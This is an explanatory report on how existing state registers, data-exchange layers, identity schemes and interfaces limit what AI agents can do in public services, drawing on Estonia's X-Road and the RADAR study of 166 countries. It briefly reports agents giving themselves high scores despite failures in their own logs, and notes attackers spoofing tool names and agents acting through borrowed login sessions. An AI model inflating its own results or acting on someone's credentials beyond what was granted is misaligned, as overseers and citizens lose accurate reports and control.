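# How a State's Existing Digital Systems Determine Where AI Agents Can Act on Their Own

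## What an AI agent needs before it can act in the state

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. In public administration, the task might be finding out which permit a café needs, filing the application or paying the fee. How far the agent gets depends partly on the model and partly on the databases, identity schemes and connections the state has already built. The same agent with the same request can complete the task in one country but only fill in a form in another.

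In a constructed case, Marta has moved into a rented flat and tells the agent on her phone to register her new address. The state she deals with varies, but her obligations are always those of Estonia. Anyone who moves there must notify the population register within 14 days, according to *Elukoha registreerimine*, the residence guidance of Valga, a town in the south of the country.

### The same request in three states

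Suppose first that the notice is a paper form. The agent can find it, fill it in from what Marta has said and look up where to send it. Marta then signs it and posts it with a copy of her identity document, and a clerk types the address into the register. A more capable model would fill in the form with fewer mistakes but couldn't complete any more of the steps. A print-and-post service could post the form, but Marta would still have to sign it.

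If the form is on a web portal, an agent can fill it in much as a person does, by reading the fields, typing and clicking. The obstacle is the login, which the state designed to confirm through an identity card or phone that Marta herself is present. She can log in and let the agent take over the session, and the notice will probably go through. But the portal will log Marta as the person who filed it, and until the session ends the agent can reach everything else she can reach there. The change also updates only the population register. If the tax office and the vehicle register keep their own address lists, somebody has to enter the new address in each. GovStack's *The Strategic Shift to Agent-Based Infrastructure*, a specification for government systems, describes the citizen under this model as "the manual connector between disconnected databases".

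Agents now navigate portals, so GovStack's claim that an automated system cannot guess its way through a confusing menu, as a person can, is out of date. *AI Agents Are Coming for Government*, the Burnes Center for Social Change's interview with Boston's chief information officer, describes machine traffic already arriving at government sites. GovStack argues more convincingly that an agent may guess when it meets a vague error message, and that a wrong guess can corrupt a person's record.

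In the third state, the population register accepts notices from other software through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or an action from another. The agent sends Marta's personal number, her new address, the date and the basis on which she uses the flat, each in its prescribed field, and receives either a confirmation or a specific error. The tax office and the vehicle register then take the address from the population register, so nobody has to enter it again.

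A register here is an official database whose entries have legal effect. A data exchange layer is the shared software and rules through which separate government systems query and update one another. Estonia's X-Road is the best-known example. Such links can automate much of a process without any AI. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) follows a Dutch birth through them. The municipality registers the child, and the data go automatically to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit for the parents to check. In 2014, a computer then made the decision in 77% of cases. Notice of the decision went to the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers began preparing the next application. Where registers work like this, a citizen's agent has less to do because the state already prepares the applications. A mistake in the first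 register also passes to the systems that use its data.

Digital public infrastructure is the set of shared national systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which many services run. IIPP's *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report* (2025), from a research institute at University College London, covers 210 countries and counts at least 64 with a digital identity system of this kind, 97 with a payment system and 103 with data exchange. By that count, at least 39 countries can move data between authorities but lack a comparable way for people to prove who they are online. Rich countries can have gaps too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Digital Public Infrastructure Act Should Be America’s Next Public Works Project* calls the American foundation "fractured and incomplete". These counts don't show whether a particular service has an interface, since a country can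 have all three systems and still offer none for a change of address.

### Agents inside the administration and agents from outside

Marta's agent comes from outside the state, can use only the interfaces that the state opens to the public, and can have no more rights than Marta has. The population register's staff might run another agent, which compares incoming notices with the building register and flags flats that do not exist. That agent works under the authority's legal powers, and the authority can connect it to internal systems closed to the public.

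The difference matters most in the third state. A data exchange layer ordinarily connects organisations. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the Estonian Information System Authority's outline of a project on agents in public services, describes the Estonian layer this way. So a state may have excellent links between its registers, and Marta's agent may still have to fill in the web form on the portal.

Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, a white paper on AI agents in government, expect several kinds of agents to coexist: those that governments build for citizens, those from platforms such as OpenAI, Google and Apple, and those that people run themselves. Ukraine's Diia.AI belongs to the first group, since a ministry runs it and citizens instruct it. The ministry can give it access that the provider of an outside product would have to request. In Multipolitan's *The Digital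 State Project*, a collection of interviews, a Ukrainian deputy minister says that people can get an income statement by asking for it in the chat.

People are already using AI to deal with public services, before governments have chosen among these options. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI driving up demand on public services. Most involve language models that produce text cheaply. This fits the example, because an AI system can deliver only documents where a state offers outsiders only a form or a mailbox.

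### Reading, acting and signing

The Estonian Information System Authority, which runs much of the country's shared digital infrastructure, began its €1 million project in May 2026 and is due to finish it in April 2028. It asks public service providers to distinguish between an agent retrieving information, performing an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature.

Marta's errand involves all three. The agent reads her current entry in the register and perhaps her tenancy agreement, and it submits the notice. Marta herself must also vouch for the contents. The English version of the notice from the town of Haapsalu (2025) requires the signatory to confirm that the details are correct and acknowledge that submitting false ones is punishable. Software can show her that declaration, but whether it can make the declaration for her is a legal question, however good the interface is.

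The Authority mainly argues that permission for one activity should not carry over to another. Permission to look up an address does not include permission to change it, and an instruction to handle a move does not settle who signs. In ordinary software all three permissions are easily granted together, as when Marta hands over her logged-in session. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* makes finer distinctions, with separate permissions to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment and act within a financial limit. Preparing a document is a useful addition because it is the most an agent can do in the paper state, and often the most a cautious person would want it to do anywhere.

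### Four conditions

Estonia already has electronic identity, digital signatures, a data exchange layer and a service for managing who may represent whom. The Authority still concluded that agents require further agreements about how software may act for someone and how each provider can verify this. An agent therefore needs more than connections between systems. Four other conditions make up the rest, and the last applies only to unattended actions, which an agent completes without a person approving that particular action.

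1. Software can reach the action. For Marta this means an API or, at a pinch, a web page that her agent can operate. The paper form fails here.
2. The law permits the agent to take the action. A statute may require a person's own signature or an official's judgement, however good the interface is.
3. The agent can prove that it has authority for the action. The register has to be able to check that the software acts for Marta, that she gave it this task and that she has not since withdrawn it. The borrowed portal session fails here, because it proves only that Marta logged in.
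4. Someone can find a wrong result and undo it, at least for the most part. A clerk can correct an address entry. A court summons that has already gone to the wrong flat is harder to call back.

The fourth condition applies to unattended actions because no one checks them first. If Marta reads each notice before it goes out, she has a chance to catch a wrong flat number. Without that check, the mistake has to be fixable afterwards. An agent that enters the wrong flat also creates work for that flat's owner, who can at least ask for the address to be removed under the rules in the Estonian Ministry of the Interior's *Legitimate request of the owner*. The registered resident then has a month to produce documents showing a right to live there.

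These conditions are a practical way to sort cases, not an established theory, and they overlap. For example, a rule that only the holder of an identity card may sign concerns both law and proof of authority, and a missing API may reflect a deliberate legal choice more than a technical gap. In *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer*, Liivak (2026) asks which agent is acting, whom it represents, what entitles it to act and who is responsible for a mistake. Liivak's employer, Nortal, sells government systems, so the title's claim of urgency should be treated with some caution, but the questions are sound. The first three subdivide the third condition. The fourth concerns who is responsible for an error, which is separate from whether anyone can reverse it. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI Won’t Transform Government Without Governable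 Data* comes closer to the first three conditions. It calls for legal clarity on automated decisions, interoperable data, and mechanisms for consent, permission and audit.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that existing systems determine what later actors can do predates AI agents. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced it through two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once had wide latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials did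 little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, a human assessor saw an application only if the student objected.

Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. The Netherlands then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central information system, in which a camera records the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine. The legislature had changed the law so that a computer could apply it. Bovens and Zouridis observe that this is much easier with rules of the form "if this, then that" than with laws that tell an official to weigh interests.

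Their main claim is that discretion, the room to choose how a rule applies, moved in these agencies to the system designers and legal staff, who decide which definitions the software uses and how to express vague terms in code. These choices can be legally wrong. An administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. An agent that acts through a register is bound by choices like these. If the address interface offers codes only for owners, tenants and family members, an agent acting for someone who sleeps in a workshop has no truthful code to send.

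Bovens and Zouridis limited the claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would also hold for teaching, nursing or policing. In their 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues report that later research confirmed it only in part. Inspectors working with new enforcement software found ways to protect their own judgement, and one pair of Dutch case studies concluded that staff had kept their discretion but the computer system hid it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that agentic systems may spread discretion further from human decision-makers. Unlike a designer's decision tree, a model that plans its own steps may not give the same answer twice, and a court may not be able to examine it.

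The other source, the white paper *The Agentic State*, is more recent and much more enthusiastic. Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, led the work, and the first version appeared in May 2025. It argues that earlier digital reform replaced paper with portals without changing how government is organised, and that agents will change that too. An expanded version followed in October, with a launch at the Tallinn Digital Summit. According to a trade-press account by ComplexDiscovery, also titled *The Agentic State*, the expanded version divides government into six layers where agents deliver visible results and six, including technical infrastructure, that make those results possible.

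In the May version, Ilves and colleagues list identity, secure messaging, payment rails, data catalogues and APIs for individual tasks as the shared infrastructure that "every agent and service depends on". They think most governments are a decade behind good commercial practice even before agents are introduced. Yet they also promise that agents can work around a government's inefficiencies without perfect data integration, by interpreting scanned files, old databases and handwritten notes. If that is right, it is unclear why the infrastructure has to come first.

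The two claims are compatible if the workaround applies to reading and preparing, and the dependence applies to acting. Ilves later described the dependence more mildly in his interview for *The Digital State Project*, saying that without reliable data, APIs and identity systems it would be very difficult to scale up agents that improve on current workflows. That leaves room for small successes without them. He also expected many of his group's ideas about where agents add value to turn out wrong. These are forecasts by practitioners with a programme to promote, and neither version of the paper tests them. The narrower claim about acting does not depend on these forecasts. An agent can interpret a badly scanned tenancy agreement, but it cannot enter Marta's address in the population register unless the state has given software a way to do so, and that can differ between services in the same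 country.

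## Testing which public services an agent can reach

An agent's action space in a given state is the set of actions it can carry out there. To determine it, someone has to try each service, or at least find out what outside software can do with it. A list of national systems isn't enough, because interfaces differ between services.

An agent can reach an online service in three ways. It can use the website as a person would. It can call an MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets AI models find and use outside tools and data. Or it can call a transaction API, which lets software submit applications, change records or make payments.

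### Operating the website

Agents that work through web pages can be used with any service that has one, and the authority has to build nothing new. Some agents read the page's underlying code, the document object model (DOM), as text. Others take screenshots and click where a person would. Pages that load their content through JavaScript cause trouble for agents that read code, and ambiguous layouts or low contrast mislead agents that work from screenshots. Checks against automated traffic can block both kinds. *RADAR*, a World Bank study of 166 countries (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), points out that the user of a blocked agent learns only that the task did not finish, not that the agent was blocked.

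An agent can also reach a service and still fail at the task. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study at the US General Services Administration, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked a browsing agent a question about USAspending, the federal website on public spending. The agent loaded the pages but did not apply the right filters, and after more than 16 minutes it gave a wrong answer. With an MCP server, getting the right answer took about a minute. This was a single test on models from 2025, and a current agent may well do better.

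The authority has already paid for its website, but agents can add to the work of the staff who have to process each request. The Burnes Center worries about agents that reserve scarce services, submit fraudulent requests or send more than an office can handle. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* reports that some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

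The authority also can't easily tell who is using the site. DemocracySpot, a blog on digital government, predicts that agents will pose as the applicants. Accountants already do something similar when they log in to tax portals with their clients' credentials. They have no formal delegation, which would give them limited powers that the portal could check.

### Calling an MCP server

An MCP server offers the model a set of tools, each with a description and a list of the inputs it needs. Mendoza and colleagues give the example of someone asking what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model finds a tool that fetches local health data and requires a year, a measure and a type of area. It passes these to the server, which turns them into a query to the dataset's API. The model then writes a sentence with the number the API returns. Because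 this kind of server works through an API, an agent can use it to do only what the API allows.

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) opened a preview in January 2026 of a server that gives agents access to its repository of official federal publications. The preview offers only basic search and retrieval, although GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* mentions agents that "perform actions".

India's National Statistics Office released a beta version of its own server the following month. By March it covered 21 statistical products, according to PIB's *AI-Driven Transformation of India’s Statistical and Data Ecosystem* (2026), a government press briefing. The connection page, MoSPI's *eSankhyiki MCP Server*, names four tools, which list datasets, list indicators, show the available filters and fetch the data. An agent can use them to answer questions about official statistics, but not to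 file or change anything.

Boston has so far chosen to connect its server only to the city's open data portal, which includes property records, rubbish collection schedules and building permits. MCP Market's *Boston Core*, a directory entry, describes the access as read-only. A builder's agent could search past permits there but couldn't apply for one. When StateScoop's *Boston’s CIO wants the public — and other city governments — to use his* appeared, the city's chief information officer, Santiago Garces, was still planning to open the server to the public. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, a podcast, Garces says such a server could also connect to a permitting system or a booking system for recreation facilities.

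Reading the server's list of tools is a quick first test. If every tool only lists or fetches data, an agent can use the server to get information, but not to file an application or change a record.

MCP servers can make agents much more accurate on information tasks. In the pilot by Mendoza and colleagues, accuracy rose from 18% to 95% with MCP servers in place. Models answered almost perfectly when the researchers gave them simulated API responses, so their difficulty was in finding the data rather than interpreting it.

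The servers also made models more likely to answer when they had no suitable tool or data. In preliminary trials, ChatGPT refused 22% of the retrieval questions and Gemini refused 80%. The refusal rate with MCP was 3.4%, but those tests used Claude, so the change of model may explain some of the drop.

A genuine number from an official server can still mislead. In one of the pilot's datasets, a set of local health estimates, most measures use survey data two years older than the release, and the API documentation doesn't make clear that this is true every year. Unless someone who knows the dataset explains this in the tool's description, an agent may present 2021 figures as 2023 figures. Outsiders can also publish servers. Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial ones for US census data and warn that attackers can copy a genuine tool's name to divert requests to themselves.

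Garces's rough estimate for making a city's open data easier to use is $20,000 or $50,000, compared with the hundreds of thousands or millions the city spends on collecting and publishing it. The work also takes staff time. Mendoza and colleagues had to check answers against the source data by hand, and they want data experts and API developers involved from the start. A server that filed applications would cost more because it would also have to check who the agent is acting for.

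### Calling a transaction API

Marta's agent used this route to register her address in the third state. Jordan and colleagues argue that documented interfaces make such exchanges more reliable and easier to audit. An MCP server can sit on top of a transaction API, because the protocol also allows tools that write data. Jordan and colleagues warn against "MCP-wash", their term for pretending that a simple API wrapper makes a service ready for agents.

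An agent using an API doesn't have to find the right button, but it still has to choose the right values. techUK (2026), a British technology trade association, describes an authorised agent that mistakenly picks the wrong document type or eligibility category because the service is poorly specified. The authority then has to sort out invalid submissions, and its register becomes less accurate. An agent that misinterprets a service may get stuck on a website before it submits anything, whereas through an API it can submit a correctly formatted but wrong application within seconds and repeat the mistake for the next person.

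This is probably the most expensive of the three routes for the authority. Staff have to state the rules precisely enough for software to apply them, and keep them up to date. The system has to check identity and authority and record each call. Mendoza and colleagues advise keeping validation and permission rules in the API itself, because a second copy in an MCP server has to be maintained separately and may no longer match the first.

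Boston is building a reusable digital identity for residents, which it first introduced for vendor registration, according to an interview with Garces in Civic Roundtable's *Spotlight on Service*. Garces expects secure identity to matter more as agents become common.

The US federal government has the same gap between information and transactions. In September 2026 it launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It answers questions about benefits and eligibility but could not file applications at launch, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Even a government's own assistant must be connected to agencies' services before it can file anything. At the launch event, the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, Robles reports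 in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026).

### How RADAR compared 166 countries

In RADAR (Readiness for AI Discovery and Agentic Reach), Jordan and colleagues separately measured how well AI systems describe a country's public services and whether an agent can reach one of them. Luukas Ilves and Manuel Kilian, who worked on *The Agentic State*, contributed to the study, so it comes partly from people who expect agents to change government.

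To test how the models describe public services, the researchers questioned GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model had 20 conversations per country, on services such as renewing an identity card, claiming unemployment benefit and contesting a tax assessment. Each conversation consisted of three plain questions in English, typically about what to do, whether there was a website, and a detail such as the fee or waiting time. In one, a newcomer asks how to register an address, the same task as Marta's.

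DeepSeek and Gemini then graded the answers, though neither graded its own. An answer could earn three points for citing official sources, three for being specific enough to act on, three for completeness and one for honesty about uncertainty. The graders checked whether official sources supported the answer, not whether it was true, because checking the facts for 20 services in 166 countries would have taken too much work. A correct answer without a source therefore scored badly. The graders often disagreed about individual answers but ranked the countries almost identically.

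The agents' only task was to find the online request for a copy of a birth certificate, or a passport application where a country had no such service online. All four models tried this by reading page code, and GPT-5, Claude and Gemini also tried it using screenshots. Each agent searched in the country's main official language, navigated the portal and stopped when it reached a login, without submitting anything.

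The agent score has six parts, each worth up to four points:

- whether a search found an official page
- how easy the portal was to navigate
- whether the portal admitted automated visitors
- how far the agent got towards an application
- whether the service had an interface for software
- how few steps the agent needed

The researchers converted the total to a scale of 0 to 10. The agents did most of the scoring themselves, and in early trials they gave nines and tens to portals where their own logs recorded serious failures. The researchers then required specific evidence for high scores and had a second model review about 15% of the runs. A country's overall score is the average of its chat score and its two agent scores.

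### What RADAR found

The chat score was higher than the average agent score in all 166 countries, by a mean of 2.37 points. Jordan and colleagues caution that the two scores measure different things and use different marking schemes, so the size of the gap means less than its direction.

| Country | Rank | Overall | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1 | 8.18 | 8.79 | 7.87 |
| India | 43 | 6.99 | not given | not given |
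| Albania | 62 | 6.69 | not given | not given |
| United Arab Emirates | 123 | 5.64 | 8.82 | 4.05 |
| Saudi Arabia | 137 | 5.32 | 8.73 | 3.61 |

The separate figures for Estonia and the Emirates follow from their overall scores and published gaps. Ukraine is not ranked, although Jordan and colleagues cite Diia.AI as an early example of an agent-based service.

In chat, the models described public services in Estonia, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia almost equally well, so nearly all of the 136-place gap in rank between Estonia and Saudi Arabia comes from the agents' results. Estonia scored 9.07, the highest of any country, when agents read page code, but only about 6.7 when they used screenshots.

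India and Albania both scored above the overall average of 6.24. An overall score can hide a large weakness because it combines the agents' results, which count for two-thirds, with the chat answers, which count for one-third. A country with excellent chat answers and mediocre agent access can score about the same as one that is fairly good at both. Anyone judging either country needs the separate scores, which Jordan and colleagues plan to release with the rest of their data.

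The chat results also help explain why an agent might fail at the start. Models gave specific, detailed answers for almost every country, but for poorer countries they lost points mainly because they cited the wrong website or a dead link. A person may notice the error and search again, but an agent that relies on the answer may begin in the wrong place.

### Does earlier infrastructure determine reach?

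The UN's E-Government Development Index combines measures of online services, telecommunications and education. It explains 69% of the variance in chat scores, but only 24% for agents that read code and 27% for agents that used screenshots. A high position on the index is therefore a much better sign that AI systems can describe a country's services than that an agent can reach them.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates score well below what their position on the index predicts, while Ghana scores 0.86 points above its prediction. National income doesn't explain the pattern, since the gap between chat and agent scores is about the same in rich and poor countries. So a government can't assume that years of digital investment have opened its services to agents.

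The relationship may be weak partly because the agent score rests on one service, while the chat score averages 20. A single hard-to-use registry website can therefore lower a whole country's agent score. That website belongs to a municipality in the Netherlands and a province in Canada, so the score may be a poor measure of the national portal.

A more serious limit is that the agents stopped at the login, so they couldn't find out whether a register behind it would accept a change from other software, or whether the change would pass from one office to another, as it can between Estonia's linked registers. The UN index doesn't measure those things directly either. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against the broad claim that digital development determines what agents can reach, but it doesn't test the narrower claim that an agent can't change a register unless the state has given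 software a way to do so.

Estonia's first place supports that narrower claim less than it seems to. RADAR mostly tests public websites. Only one of the six parts of its agent score concerns interfaces for software, and that part was zero in 84% of cases. If the six parts count equally, a country with no such interface can still score up to 8.3 out of 10. The scoring guide also gives X-Road as an example of what earns full marks for this part, although a citizen's own agent can't simply call X-Road.

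Jordan and colleagues hypothesize that newer portals do badly when they rely on JavaScript and aggressively block automated traffic. They call this a "sophistication penalty". It would explain why some digitally advanced states rank so low, but the researchers did not measure any feature of portal architecture.

Countries with more pages under their internet domain in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, tended to have better agent scores than the UN index predicted. The page count was available for only 59 countries and explained about 9% of the variation that the index did not. A World Bank measure of government effectiveness predicted the scores of code-reading agents about as well as the UN index did (26% against 24%). This fits the view that maintenance matters as well as the original investment, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it.

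A state's existing systems don't fully determine whether agents can use its public web pages, because a web team can give pages stable addresses or change how they load without rebuilding the state's registers. Creating a register that other software can update is a much larger job, so agents will be limited for longer in a state that never started it.

### Barriers worth keeping

A portal can have a low agent score without being at fault. Portals that blocked agents at the entrance, with a CAPTCHA or something else, received no points for admitting automated visitors, whether or not they had a good reason for the block. Jordan and colleagues scored portals this way to keep the measurement separate from the policy question of when an authority should let agents in.

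Government sites have reasons to keep some software out, because attackers use it to try stolen passwords in bulk, copy data and overload servers. A fraudster can use a birth certificate to support a false identity, so an authority may reasonably want to know who is requesting one before an agent gets far into the process. In countries that restrict information, a low score may also reflect a political decision that redesigning the portal would not change.

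The researchers ran all their agents from a single location in the United States, so a portal that blocks foreign traffic would score badly even if a resident's agent could use it without trouble. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the scores of individual countries, including Saudi Arabia, whose score is therefore not proof of poor design.

They recommend removing obstacles from pages that explain eligibility, documents, fees and opening hours. They don't extend this advice to login, payment and identity checks, where an obstacle may be appropriate. They would rather limit the number of automated requests than block all automated traffic. In the longer term, they favour licensing agents and letting citizens grant them a digital power of attorney.

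Some barriers also shut out the people a service is meant for. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* finds that measures such as fees are the fastest response to a surge of AI-written requests but often make access less equal. An authority that introduces a fee to deter agents also charges people who apply without an agent.

An authority can identify the kind of barrier it has by comparing how agents perform when they browse from screenshots and when they read the page's code. If they succeed only from screenshots, the likely cause is the way the page loads or a filter against automated traffic. If they succeed only with the code, the layout is probably confusing. It makes sense to repeat the test from inside the country and after every major change to the site. To test services behind the login, the authority needs a test environment with invented residents, where an agent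 can submit an application without creating a real one. How reliable the agent must be there is a separate decision.

### If agents can operate any website

If agents become good enough to use any website, governments may not need to build APIs. Almost every digital service already has a website, whereas building an API for each one would take years and a lot of money. The tools are also improving quickly. When Jordan and colleagues first collected data in December 2025, they found only one production-ready product that could browse by screenshot without help. By the following spring, they could run the same test with three models.

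*From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), an article from the Inter-American Development Bank, suggests that agents using MCP may be able to coordinate work across public systems that governments have not fully integrated. But somebody still has to connect each system to the protocol, and, according to the article, governments will still need policies for sharing and managing data.

By mid-2026, agents' performance did not yet support the objection. Jordan and colleagues cite OSWorld2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, of which the best agent completed about a fifth. The benchmark doesn't test government portals, and results of this kind go out of date within months. If unreliable browsing were the only problem, a government could reasonably wait for better agents.

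Better browsing doesn't solve the problem of authority, though. The portal still can't distinguish Marta from an agent using her session, and a more capable agent can do more with everything else the session gives it access to. Agents also can't browse to a dataset or an action that has no web page.

A state could meet part of this objection without building an API by giving agents their own login to the existing website, with rights limited to one task. That might be the sensible choice for a town that handles a few dozen permits a year. An API would probably pay for itself at a tax office with millions of filings, through faster processing and clearer error messages.

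The objection therefore holds for reading public pages and preparing forms, and often for applications that a person checks before submitting. But for an agent to act unattended, the authority has to recognise it and know what its user has allowed it to do.

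## Estonia: what linked registers let an agent do

Estonia ranks first in RADAR mostly because of its public web pages. After login, what an agent can do depends on X-Road, which links the databases of authorities and companies, and on the electronic identity and signatures that people use alongside it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a tax official needs Marta's address, which the population register holds. The X-Road architecture specification (2015) describes the route such a request takes.

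1. The official logs in to the tax office's own information system, which decides what this official may look up. The system writes a request that identifies the tax office, the official and the service it wants from the register.
2. The system hands the request to the tax office's security server, a standard component that manages keys, signatures and logs so that the office doesn't have to build these itself. The server keeps a recent copy of the X-Road membership list and uses it to confirm that the register is a member.
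3. The security server signs the request with the tax office's signing key. It opens an encrypted connection to the register's security server, and each server proves its identity to the other with a certificate. The tax office's server also sends recent proof that its certificates are still valid.
4. The register's security server checks the signature and certificates, and then whether the tax office has the right to use this particular service. The register grants these rights itself. As X-Road explains on its security page, publishing a service doesn't automatically give other members access to it.
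5. The request reaches the register's own system, which looks up the address and writes a reply.
6. The reply returns through the same two servers, this time with the register's signature.
7. Both security servers log the exchange and later obtain a time stamp for it from a trusted authority.

A central server supplies the membership list and the security rules, but the data go straight from the register to the tax office. The signature and the time stamp together prevent the tax office from later denying that it sent the request. By default, each security server collects time stamps for all its new messages once a minute, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road*, a guide from NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops the software. If time-stamping fails, the server keeps forwarding messages for up to four hours and then stops, because it would become hard to prove when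 an exchange took place.

A request to change Marta's address would take the same route. Whether a message reads a record or changes it depends on which of the register's services receives it.

### What X-Road checks and what it leaves to its members

X-Road establishes which organisation sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The tax office has to identify its own users. It includes the official's identity in the request, and the register relies on the tax office to have identified the official correctly.

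An AI agent inside the tax office would use the same connection. If an official told it to check 5,000 addresses overnight, the register would receive 5,000 correctly signed requests, each with whatever user identity the tax office's system had put in. At the register, the agent's requests would look different from the official's only if the tax office had given the agent its own account. The user accounts in the requesting system are therefore the first thing to check when judging such a project.

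X-Road also has no way to check why someone wants the data. According to X-Road's *Security Server Architecture*, only those who have signed an agreement with the provider get access, and the agreement can name the permitted purposes. But a lookup for a tax debt has the same form as one made out of curiosity. Members can negotiate more detailed terms in X-Road 8, a newer version. NIIS's *Sharing experience and promoting innovation* explains that these terms can set conditions for access and rules for using the data afterwards, whereas the existing access rights only allow or refuse an organisation. Somebody would still have to check that the recipient follows the rules.

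The logs have limits too. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes them as usable in court, but members can choose to record only the metadata. Such a log can show that the tax office queried the register at a certain time, but not what the reply contained. Each party keeps its own log, and X-Road gives no third party access to the data, so an investigator has to ask the organisations involved for their logs. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* adds that people usually reach personal data through several channels, including websites and mobile apps, and that the message log covers only X-Road. If an agent reads Marta's record on the register's own website, an investigator has to look in that website's logs.

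Marta's own agent can't start at step 1, because Marta is not an X-Road member. The company behind the agent could join, as banks and other businesses already have. It would need an agreement with the operator of every register whose services it wanted, and each operator would have to trust how the company logs people in. A large bank can manage that, but a solo developer probably can't.

### How an exchange becomes an action

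A reply that gives an official Marta's address doesn't change any record or right. For an exchange to change someone's legal position, the state has to know who wants the change, that person has to commit to it in a form a court would accept, and the new entry has to count as the official one. Estonia lets people do all of this electronically.

People identify themselves through a national authentication service. They can log in to e-MTA, the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's portal, with an Estonian identity card, Mobile-ID, the Smart-ID app or an EU digital identity card, according to the board's *For foreigners*. The first three can also create electronic signatures. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, qualified electronic signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones. The planned mobile app for e-Residency, the Estonian scheme that gives foreigners a digital identity, is meant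 to offer qualified signatures too.

In the *E-Business Register Portal*, run by RIK, the state's centre for registers, a company director can see the companies she is connected with, change their data, and submit applications and annual reports. She can sign these only with an Estonian ID card, Smart-ID or Mobile-ID. Once the register has accepted a change, a bank that checks the company there sees the new details.

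The director's signature is personal and requires her to enter a PIN. An X-Road message carries an organisation's signature, which the security server adds automatically to whatever the organisation's system sends. An agent inside an authority could therefore send messages under the authority's signature with nobody present. An agent working for the director can prepare the application but has to wait for her to sign it. If she gave the agent her phone and PIN, the register could not verify whether she had agreed to anything.

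### Services that read and services that write

Estonia's tax board alone answered about 1.22 million X-Road requests a day between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Nortal's *Estonia's Tax and Customs Board answers around 1.22 million requests per day*. The requests went to 260 services in 58 subsystems. The largest user was the e-invoicing platform Fitek, which checks the VAT number on each invoice, followed by SEB bank.

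Checking a VAT number only reads a record. The board also has subsystems for VAT and payroll returns, which companies must have some way to file. But Nortal had to infer what individual subsystems do, and a high total number of requests could include very few that change anything.

Companies already send people's tax data to the tax board without AI, though they differ in when the taxpayer has to agree. Lightyear, an investment platform, can send a customer's interest and dividends to the tax board for the annual return. The customer must then log in to e-MTA, check the figures and approve them.

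Under LHV bank's *Terms and Conditions of Salary Payment*, an employer using the bank's salary service authorises it in advance to forward payroll data to the tax board. The employer also authorises the board to treat the payroll return as filed if the board finds no mistakes by the due date and nobody has changed the data. The employer must still check that the return was filed and the tax was paid, and LHV accepts no responsibility for late filing.

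LHV also offers an account for people who sell services on a small scale. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Entrepreneur account* explains that the bank reports the account to the board and sets aside the tax when a customer pays into it.

The salary service counts as an unattended action because the employer doesn't approve each return. It works because the software always sends the same kind of data to the same recipient, and because the employer has until the due date to correct a mistake. An AI agent that chooses its own steps isn't limited to one kind of data and one recipient unless somebody restricts it to a similarly narrow task.

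At least one state system already lets outside software do more than look things up. RIK offers small businesses an accounting program called e-Financials, which has an API. The developer iseppo has built an unofficial MCP server on that API, *e-arveldaja MCP Server*, with 130 tools that agents such as Claude Code can use. The server stores each company's booking rules and the results of receipt checks, so an agent can evidently help keep the books. However, a bookkeeping entry has less legal weight than an entry in the business register, and a person still has to sign the company's annual report.

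### Bürokratt mostly answers questions

Bürokratt is the state's assistant, a network of chatbots on the websites of public bodies. The government published the idea in February 2020. Under the plan, people would reach all public services through one conversation, by voice if they liked, without having to know which institution was responsible.

The network has grown, although the counts are not quite comparable. Estonia's chief data officer gave the often-quoted figure of 18 organisations in October 2025, according to Apolitical, an online platform for public servants. OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an AI policy database entry that the OECD has since updated, gives 22 "public-sector service environments" for March 2026. One organisation may run several of these, so four more organisations haven't necessarily joined.

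At first, staff had to teach each chatbot a fixed set of questions and answers. Bürokratt is now moving to large language models that look up answers in sources chosen by each institution. The state's electronic identity site, id.ee, was the first to switch, and the Information System Authority reports better answers with less upkeep. The next steps include a classifier that passes a question to the right institution's assistant.

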